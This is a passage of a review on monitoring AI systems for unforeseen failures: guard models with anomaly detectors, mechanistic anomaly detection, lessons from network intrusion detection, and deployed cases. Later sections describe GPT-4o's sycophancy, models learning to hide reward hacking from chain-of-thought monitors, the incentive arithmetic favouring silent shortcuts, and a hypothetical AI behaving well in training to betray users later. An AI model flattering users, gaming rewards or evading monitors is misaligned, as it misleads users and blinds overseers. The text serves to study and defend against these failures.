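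In another experiment, general-purpose language models rated how well a conversation followed a set of rules and how certain they were of that judgement. This is the most direct way to have a monitor report uncertainty. The method worked poorly alone because the models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings. Keeping false positives at 1% therefore required a threshold so strict that the rule-following rating caught no failures for five of the six models tested. The certainty rating was more useful when added to the Gemma 2 9B guard model, where it raised average recall on unseen failures to 34.0%.

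Larger guard models generally did better, but the detectors could make up for a large difference in size. A guard model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B caught 21.5% of the unseen failures on average, and 29.9% with both detectors. One based on Qwen2.5-32B, about 20 times larger, caught 28.5% without them. The smaller model was still worse on familiar harms (84.2% compared with 88.6%).

This comparison doesn't hold for the Gemma models. With both detectors, the 2-billion-parameter version caught 27.4% of unseen failures, less than the 31.3% the 9-billion-parameter guard model caught alone. Adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter version raised its average by less than half a point. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the largest Gemma model badly, because they used the same settings for every size. So the evidence that detectors can replace a much larger guard model comes from one family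 of models.

### Whether varied training data is enough

Commercial developers train guard models on many more kinds of harm than Feng and colleagues did. If the training data are varied enough, a guard model might learn to recognise harm in general, and developers wouldn't need a separate detector.

To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out failures to the training data and measured recall on the others. Adding hidden tool calls, for example, raised recall on failed tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. But some of the failures resemble each other, so such a gain may depend on having a similar failure in the training data, and wouldn't occur for a failure unlike any of those included.

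They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. In the "union" version, they trained six guard models, each with one extra kind of failure in its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" version, they trained a single guard model on all six extra kinds. Both versions can benefit when one of the extra kinds closely resembles the failure left out of training, but only the second can learn from the kinds in combination.

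| Failure tested | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

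Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but for most failures the two versions were close, and for jailbreaks the union did better. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

The comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six guard models in the union flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. If the union were also limited to 1%, its recall would fall.

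The extra training data also improved recall more than the detectors did. The all-but-one models caught 51.8% of the failures they hadn't seen, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. For a developer who can describe six more kinds of failure, collecting examples of them seems better than adding a detector, though the developer can do both. But the gain depends on the next failure resembling earlier ones. Insecure code apparently bore little resemblance to the other six failures, since a guard model trained on all of them still missed 98% of it.

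### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues tested how often flagging unfamiliar inputs causes false alarms by translating harmless conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, while adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. The language models' certainty ratings raised it to only 1.1%, but they also improved recall the least.

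The test contained no harmful Swahili conversations, so a monitor that never flagged anything in Swahili would also score 0%. The guard model's 0% false-positive rate therefore doesn't show whether it could interpret the harmless conversations.

After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data the Mahalanobis monitor uses to define normal conversations, it flagged only 7.6% of the other harmless Swahili conversations. Its average recall on the original test sets, which include familiar harms, stayed at 44.8%.

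A few examples can have such a large effect because the distance is measured in standard deviations of the data. Suppose 10,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the average in that direction, so their distance is 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data raises the standard deviation to about 4.6, which cuts their distance to about 22.

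The same change reduces the distance of every other conversation that is unusual in that direction, including a harmful conversation in Swahili. It even reduces the distance of conversations 100 units away on the opposite side, although none of the 20 examples is near them.

Adding examples therefore partly restores a closed list, but one of approved cases instead of known harms. The monitor still flags anything far from all of them, like a default-deny rule. However, an ordinary allowlist contains exact items that someone has checked, whereas each addition here approves a whole region based on a few conversations. The detector contributes much less after the addition, so whether the Swahili region is safe to approve depends on how well the guard model detects harm in Swahili. To find out, Feng and colleagues would have to translate the harmful test sets too and measure recall before and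 after adding the 20 examples.

A developer also has to find out which harmless cases to add. Many false alarms in a widely spoken language would be obvious within hours, but rarer topics and ways of writing would produce only a few flags each, and someone would have to understand each flagged case well enough to approve it.

### Asking whether an answer arose for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find unusual causes of a model's output, whether or not the input or output is itself unusual. A conversation in Swahili, for example, is an unusual input, but the assistant may be producing its answers in the usual way.

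Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. In his example, a diamond lies in a vault and a model predicts what the security cameras will show. On a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new case, the model predicts that the diamond will appear because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A monitor that looks only at the predicted picture passes both cases, since the picture is the same. A monitor that could detect why the model predicted it would flag the new case.

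ARC states the problem in terms of a function f, which gives a number for some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. For a new input x*, the monitor has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

the usual reasons explain, where E[f] is the average over the trusted cases.

Since nobody knows in advance which reasons are bad, ARC proposes assuming only that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

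Suppose that ε is 1%, so an acceptable set of explanations must cover at least 99% of the trusted cases. In those cases, the diamond appears safe 90% of the time because nobody tried to steal it, 9.5% of the time because the guards stopped a thief, and 0.5% of the time because of tampering that went unnoticed. A set that leaves out tampering still covers 99.5% of the cases, so the monitor flags a new case of tampering. A set that leaves out the guards covers only 90.5%, so every acceptable set includes them, and the monitor doesn't flag a new case in which they stop a thief. The monitor can therefore work even if the trusted data contains a little undetected harm.

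If thefts are rarer and the guards account for only 0.5% of the trusted cases, an explanation that leaves out the guards still covers 99.5%, so the monitor flags a successful defence just as it flags tampering. ARC acknowledges that the method may flag a creative new solution as readily as a deception. One proposal is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A real defence affects both sensors through a single fact, that the diamond is safe, while a thief has to fool each one separately. ARC had not worked out how to do this in general.

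A more basic obstacle is that nobody has a precise definition of a "reason" inside a neural network, or a reliable way to find one. Whether two actions share a reason also depends on how finely the reasons are described. An AI system might behave well in training because this helps it gain power later, then betray its users for the same purpose. In one sense, it acted for the same reason both times. ARC hopes that a finer description would separate the two cases, since honest answers depend on what the system believes and dishonest ones on its strategy.

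### Tests on models with two ways of answering

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested simpler versions of the idea on language models that it had trained to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. The detectors were trained only on Alice's questions and had to pick out Bob's. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95, a strong result.

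Part of that success came from the names in the prompts. A detector trained only on prompts containing "Alice" could flag any prompt without that name, regardless of how the model reached its answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names for each character. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on nearly every task.

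The results then depended heavily on the model and the task. The table gives average AUROC across the detectors, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for the two characters on both the population and the sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to detect. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, which covers the same comparison, calls the results discouraging. Llama is the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to show whether these anomalies are generally harder to find in more capable models, but if they are, the method would work worst on the models where people need it most.

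Most of the detectors measured how unusual the activations were, as the Mahalanobis detector in MOOD does, so they didn't really examine reasons either. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution patching, a more mechanistic approach that estimates how much the answer would change if some part of the network behaved differently. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already found that such methods didn't consistently beat those that use only activations. In the later tests, the two kinds of detector made partly different mistakes, but simply combining them didn't help.

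When Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, both characters say the same thing. The detectors generally still separated the characters about as well as when the answers differed, which no monitor could do from the answers alone. This result does support the basic idea, but it doesn't prove that the detectors picked up Bob's reasoning, since the model may just represent which group a name belongs to.

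Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will need better detectors and tests. They also note that their tasks and triggers are artificial.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats an output as anomalous if its method can't attribute the model's behaviour to trusted data. The tests mostly use backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and triggered by a particular signal. The method also did about as well as existing ones at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and inputs altered to fool the model.

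Researchers use backdoors partly because they know exactly when a backdoor is active, and partly because they have no reliable supply of models that deceive people without having been made to. But a backdoor may be easier to separate from normal behaviour than a harmful tendency that develops during training and uses the same parts of the network as everything else. Good results on backdoors are therefore encouraging but limited evidence about deception that nobody planted.

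### Learning how attacks depart from normal

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks requests combining a picture with text. Its training method falls between learning from attacks and learning only from harmless inputs. The main training data were just 239 harmless pairs. Software made imitation attacks from these pairs by mismatching the picture and text, inserting a harmful concept, or adding misleading instructions. The monitor learned a separate score for each kind of departure and added the three scores.

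SelfGuard's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 on three collections of real attacks. All the harmless test inputs came from the same collection, so a monitor might have done well just by recognising that collection. Jing and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the harmful and harmless inputs were all pictures of text with similar changes in font and colour. SelfGuard scored 0.998, while the three competing monitors scored between 0.17 and 0.59. This is good evidence that SelfGuard had learned more than what attacks look like.

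A monitor with a high AUROC still needs a threshold for flagging inputs. At the strictest setting Jing and colleagues published, SelfGuard caught 68.8% of attacks, and 98.7% of its flags were correct. If the test had as many harmless inputs as attacks, the false positive rate was about 1%, the same as in MOOD. A looser setting caught 91.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 5.5%.

SelfGuard also wrongly flagged some unusual but harmless requests. It flagged 20.2% of a set of long, complex or heavily formatted questions, fewer than any of its competitors, and 18.3% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

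The monitor needs no real attacks for training, but it does need a list. One of its three parts compares each request with stored descriptions of 13 categories of harm. Used alone, that part had an AUROC of 0.91 with all 13 categories and 0.74 with only one. Jing and colleagues argue that the stored categories help the monitor recognise harmful meaning in general, not just the harms listed, and a new harm may well resemble a stored one. But performance improved steadily as categories were added, which suggests that coverage matters. The three kinds of imitation attack are also a list, since they reflect what the designers already knew about how attacks differ from normal requests.

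### Harm that looks normal

SelfGuard did worst on a test in which the picture and the text are each harmless and become dangerous only together. Its AUROC there was 0.85, well above the best competitor's 0.66 but clearly below its own results on other tests. Neither part of such a request is suspicious by itself, and the two may fit together well.

Any monitor that compares a case with normal ones can miss harm that looks normal, but measuring something else can help. For example, a monitor can spot a failed tool more easily by comparing the assistant's claim with the program's error message than by measuring how unusual the conversation is. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an ambitious version of the same strategy, since it would examine what caused an answer instead of how the answer looks.

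Attackers also search for harmful requests that look normal to the monitor, but Feng and colleagues used fixed test sets, which don't adapt to it. Jing and colleagues tested pictures that software had optimised to make a model misbehave, and SelfGuard's AUROC stayed above 0.96. But the software hadn't optimised them to get past SelfGuard as well. They didn't test attacks that adapt both the picture and the text to the monitor, and leave this for future work.

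A developer could check for insecure code by running an ordinary security scanner on whatever the assistant writes. The scanner would probably catch the hole in the car repair app, because scanners have checked for that kind of hole for years.

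## What network security learned from signatures and anomaly detectors

A security scanner finds the hole in the car repair app by looking for a known pattern. Network defenders have relied on such patterns for decades, while researchers have tried to add detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like. Network security has the longest record of any field of how the two approaches perform in daily use.

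### Two kinds of detector

An intrusion detection system watches a computer or network for signs of attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies. A signature detector raises an alarm when something matches a stored description of undesirable behaviour. An anomaly detector treats anything unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect.

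A signature can be very simple. One rule examined in *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) raises an alert whenever an outside computer identifies itself as OpenVAS, a program that looks for security holes. The rule runs on Suricata, a widely used signature detector.

In 1987, Dorothy Denning introduced the premise behind anomaly detection, that attacks look different from normal use. Her system, IDES, built a profile of each user from records such as login frequency, password failures and session length. Someone with a stolen password would probably behave differently from its owner, even if no signature described the theft. Axelsson noted that such detectors may be able to find new attacks, but that an attacker might gradually train one to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

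Researchers proposed combining the two strategies as early as 1988. SRI, an American research institute, did so in NIDES, a system that compared users' activity with their past behaviour and applied rules for known types of intrusion.

### Why operators kept using signatures

More than 20 years after Denning's paper, *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) found hardly any machine-learning detectors in real networks. Operators used Snort, a signature detector similar to Suricata.

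Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training data than things that don't. Their examples of successful uses included text recognition and spam filtering. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has to recognise abnormal traffic after learning only from normal traffic.

The anomaly detector makes a closed-world assumption of its own. It treats any traffic outside its description of normal as an attack, so that description has to be complete. Denning's premise that attacks look unusual is too weak to justify this, because the detector also relies on the converse, that whatever looks unusual is an attack. Clark's completion of a database likewise strengthens "if" to "if and only if".

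According to Sommer and Paxson, a closed-world assumption can work well if the model is very precise or mistakes are cheap. Network traffic makes precision difficult, partly because it comes in bursts. Averaging over longer periods usually smooths out bursts. If events are independent, making the periods 100 times longer cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. But Sommer and Paxson pointed to measurements of office network traffic with bursts on every time scale from a hundredth of a second to 100 seconds. The variance of such traffic falls only in proportion to

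m^(−β), with β between 0 and 1,

where m is the length of the averaging period. If β is 0.4, the same change cuts the standard deviation only to about 40% of its original value. A threshold high enough to tolerate these bursts also gives attackers more room.

Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

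### The gap between abnormal and malicious

Even a correct report that something is unusual may be of little use to an operator, who needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this difference the semantic gap. Suppose a computer sends ten times its usual amount of data at three in the morning. The detector's measurement is the same whether someone is stealing files or the owner has installed a new backup program.

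Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks*, made a similar point about software designed to avoid detection. They listed six mistaken assumptions behind many learned detectors, the first being that the training data contain every class the detector will meet. Even when the only labels are "intrusion" and "no intrusion", each covers many kinds of activity, some of them unknown.

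The second mistake on their list is to treat an anomaly as an intrusion. New users, programs and servers regularly change what a network does, while people who write stealthy malware try to make it look normal. An unfamiliar event may therefore be more likely to be harmless than to be stealthy malware. Rudd and colleagues recommended using anomaly detection only to establish that the training data don't support a decision. The system should then label the case "unknown" and leave it to an operator or another check.

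The survey's list also includes the assumption that a detector's alarms don't need explanations. Even a detector that is nearly always right wastes time if the operator can't tell what triggered an alarm. The survey argues from published research, and Terrance Boult, who co-wrote it, also helped design OpenMax, so its preference for open-set methods isn't surprising. It also supports keeping signatures, because much of the malware that defenders detect is already known and attackers with little expertise keep reusing it.

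### How rare harm turns good detectors into bad alarms

Axelsson calculated how low a false positive rate an operator would need. He imagined a small office network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms are correct, and if it catches 70% of them, 58% are. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct even if it catches every intrusion.

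Axelsson took studies of power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. He then compared published test results with his requirement. The anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature detector in a large US military evaluation came close to meeting the requirement. The signature detectors in that evaluation did much worse on attacks new to them. Their false alarms didn't increase, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same.

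The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate, roughly what the best combined monitor achieved in Feng and colleagues' tests. The monitor raises 45 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in 223 is correct. For half the alerts to be correct at this recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0045%, or about one harmless conversation in 22,000.

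Only 55 of the nearly 990,000 conversations that raise no alarm are harmful. But as Axelsson observed, when harm is this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, no matter how little the detector catches.

### Adding a second reviewer

An operator can reduce the false alerts by having a second, more careful reviewer check everything the monitor flags. Suppose this reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives. The table shows the rounded results for the same million conversations.

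| Arrangement | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| Reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of harmless flags | 41 | 100 | 29% |
| Reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of harmless flags | 41 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Looser monitor (60% recall, 5% false positives), reviewer wrong on 1% | 54 | 500 | 10% |

In the second row, a person who spends a minute on each remaining alert needs under two and a half hours a day, compared with 167 hours when the monitor is used alone. The reviewer reads only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be much slower and more expensive than the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers use a similar arrangement.

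The reviewer can't recover the 55 harmful conversations that the monitor passed, and it misses a few more. To catch more of them, the operator has to loosen the monitor, as in the last row, and accept more work at both stages. The gain also depends on the monitor and the reviewer making different mistakes. A harmless conversation that fools the monitor may well fool the reviewer too, so the reviewer's error rate could be 1% on ordinary traffic but 10% on flagged traffic. A developer therefore has to test the reviewer on conversations that the monitor has flagged.

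### Practice since 2010

Signatures remain central to network security. Teuwen and Zambon report that many security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks, still rely heavily on them. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) calls Suricata, a signature-based detector, the de facto standard. Both papers study signature rules, so they don't show how often commercial products also use learned detectors. But *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which presents a learned detector, also describes a persistent gap between academic prototypes and working systems.

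One reason for the gap is that tests still overstate how well learned detectors work. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows that randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets can substantially inflate the results. Records from one attack can then end up in both sets, which makes the test too easy. The paper also warns that overall scores can hide severe failures. For example, a detector that catches all 9,900 network scans in a test and none of the 100 data thefts has an overall recall of 99%.

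More data are available than in 2010. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) reviewed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, though they describe the lack of data as a long-standing obstacle. According to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), evaluations often ignore the constraints companies face when they use detection systems.

Network security uses machine learning as the second stage described above, to classify, rank and group the alerts that signature detectors raise. Teuwen and Zambon warn that the machine learning tools often fail to produce useful results because the alerts they receive are so poor.

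They studied two organisations monitored by a commercial security centre, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. Over 390 days, signature rules produced about 30 million alerts, while the centre reported 42 incidents, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. Analysts didn't have to read them all, because the total includes alerts from rules the centre had switched off for being too noisy. The centre also generally counted an attack as an incident only if at least one step had succeeded.

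Signatures have a semantic gap too. One noisy rule flags programs that identify themselves with the default name of a common programming tool, because some malware does so, but many harmless programs also do. Teuwen and Zambon found that rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they relied on such indirect signs or didn't check whether an attack had succeeded.

Signatures for known malicious web domains helped detect 32 of the 42 incidents. Seven incidents triggered signatures no more than a week old, and four of those triggered no others. Another ten were detected only by signatures that nobody had updated for more than two years. One signature from 2014, written for a network of hijacked computers called Zeus, detected a different infection that generated domain names in a similar way. A defender who deletes old entries to tidy a bank could lose this kind of protection.

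The centre said it had missed no incidents, judging from its dealings with customers. An intrusion that neither the centre nor the customer noticed wouldn't appear in this record, so the data can't show what share of intrusions the signatures caught.

Teuwen and colleagues could measure missed attacks in an experiment because they knew which traffic was harmful. They asked 60 participants, mostly master's students, to write rules from a few recordings of traffic, then tested the rules on both those recordings and hidden ones. In one exercise, participants saw a single recording of a successful attack while 23 related recordings, some of them harmless, stayed hidden. Participants' average recall was 59%, and three experts averaged 65%. These averages seem to include an easy warm-up. In the three main exercises, participants averaged between 37% and 52%. Only about half the participants kept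 working on a rule after it had passed the visible tests, and most of them didn't improve it consistently. The experiment suggests that a signature can miss many variants of an attack even when its author has an example to work from.

*A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) notes that rules for searching message contents fail completely when those contents are encrypted.

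Researchers still hope to combine the strengths of both approaches. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial networks, reports that combinations consistently catch more attacks with fewer false alarms than either approach alone. It ranks the approaches only qualitatively because the studies it covers are too different to compare directly. *DeepWeave* (2026) joins learned traffic patterns to validated rules and reports better control of false positives. This takes about 0.28 milliseconds per connection record. These are research results, so it is unclear whether such a combination would work as well in an ordinary security centre.

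### How far the comparison applies to language models

Chatbot operators have the same problem with rare harm, and their users may be even more varied than traffic on an office network. Feng and colleagues' monitor gave a clear example of the semantic gap when it flagged harmless Swahili conversations. It correctly detected that they were unusual but mistakenly treated this as a sign of harm.

But a chatbot monitor usually has much better evidence about what an event means, because it can read the whole conversation, while a network detector may see only the size and timing of encrypted messages. A language model can also act as the second reviewer, which was the job of a single security officer in Axelsson's example. If each review costs one cent, checking 10,000 flags a day costs $100. This makes a looser first monitor more practical than it was for network operators in 2010. A second review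 doesn't help when the meaning of a case depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a user is authorised to see a file.

The success of signatures carries over less well to attack banks. A known domain name is a useful signature because infected computers have to contact it and a rule can match it exactly. Chatbot users can reword a harmful request, so the experiments with guard models are better evidence about attack banks than the record of Snort or Suricata.

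Some language model failures have no attacker. An assistant that falsely reports success leaves no stolen data or ransom note to find later, so its operator may learn about a smaller share of its failures than a network defender does of intrusions. Waiting for incidents and then writing signatures would work poorly for such failures.

Operators of AI systems do have more ways to respond to an alarm without knowing what caused it. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) proposed putting an anomaly detector in front of an image classifier. If the detector finds signs of tampering, a self-driving car could pull over and wait for instructions, and a medical system could ask for a new scan. A chatbot operator could send an unusual conversation to a slower reviewer or have the assistant ask the user a question. These responses make false alarms less harmful, which brings them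 closer to meeting Sommer and Paxson's second condition, that mistakes do little harm. Refusing every unusual request does not, because each false alarm leaves a user without an answer.

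## What deployed AI systems show

Outsiders know less about how chatbots fail in use than about network intrusions, and most of what they know comes from AI developers' accounts. A few of these accounts are detailed enough to show which checks a failure passed and what those checks did not cover.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

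OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the update |
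| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of OpenAI's launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

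The A/B test was a poor substitute, because people often like being agreed with. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones do well in such a test. A good result then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 13%.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good test results but made a few testers uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But a vague warning can be stronger evidence than a precise measurement of something else. If testers feel uneasy about half of all flawed updates and a tenth of sound ones, their unease raises the probability of a flaw from 13% to about 43%.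 OpenAI's review doesn't give the real rates, but a developer could estimate them by recording testers' impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

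Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. Shifting 10 percentage points of weight to the ratings reduces its lead to 0.1. Two such changes together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, although a developer who tested each change separately would have found no problem.

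OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, monitored it over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, which adds one more item to the list of problems it checks for. It also promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good. The second change does more to avoid the closed-world assumption, because a tester can now stop a launch over a problem that nobody has defined, but it will also delay some harmless updates.

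OpenAI acknowledges in its review that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems. Real use revealed this problem fairly quickly because the change was obvious to many people. Relying on it would work less well for a flaw that users enjoy or one that causes harm over months.

### When training removes the warning sign

A developer can ruin a test for misconduct by training against it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that reading the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than looking only at actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini this way, even though it is the weaker model. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model's behaviour improved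 at first, but with more training, models learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

Google came across the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

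If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentions and no others, its recall would fall from about 89% to 64%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end, and the monitor would miss 46 of them, compared with 11 before. Someone who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

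The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind such results. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task succeeds 50% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 80% of the time. Success earns 1 point, and a shortcut that the monitor detects costs 1 point. If the monitor detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model writes about but only 10% of the silent ones, the average rewards are:

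- honest attempt: 0.5
- shortcut mentioned in the reasoning: 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1
- silent shortcut: 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

Training therefore favours silent shortcuts, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. In Google's run, about one shortcut in nine was already silent at the start, and training only had to make that pattern more common.

Honest attempts score best only if the monitor detects more than 30% of silent shortcuts. Raising the penalty to 5 points lowers this requirement to 6%, but an honest attempt then loses more points for each false accusation. If the monitor detects no silent shortcuts, no penalty can make honest attempts score best.

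Baum argues that improving the monitor helps but does not solve the underlying problem, because more training can also make a model better at evading the monitor. Separate training in following safety rules may not be enough either, because a model could learn to follow them only in situations that resemble that training. These arguments about incentives show which behaviour training favours, but not how quickly a given model will learn it.

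A monitor that looks for known signs of misconduct relies on misconduct leaving those signs. This assumption may be nearly true when the developer builds the monitor, then become false because the developer trains the model against the monitor. Google therefore doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, although this means giving up a direct way of correcting bad reasoning. A developer can still put some pressure on the reasoning to look clean, for instance by training many versions of a model and keeping the one whose reasoning looks cleanest.

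Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model trained on it.

### Grouping real conversations

Looking at how people use a system is another way to find missing items. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduces a tool for this and points out that evaluations and red teaming depend on knowing in advance what to look for. Clio instead groups real conversations so that analysts can look for anything unexpected.

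The accompanying paper, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explains the steps. A language model first summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries with a standard method called k-means. For embeddings x₁ to xₙ, k-means looks for k centres that make

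Σ ‖xᵢ − nearest centre‖²

as small as possible. A language model then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost around $490 at the same rate.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio sorts topics well, but the test didn't measure how often analysts find a harm they weren't looking for. The evidence that they find such harms comes from individual cases.

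In September 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a perfect classifier of single conversations would have passed them all. Clio also showed that existing classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when the user asked for a translation, and that they flagged harmless conversations, such as job seekers asking for help with their CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

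Anthropic compared its classifiers' and Clio's ratings of how concerning each group of conversations was, and found a correlation of 0.71. Developers can look for mistakes where the ratings differ, but the comparison doesn't reveal harms that both systems rate as harmless.

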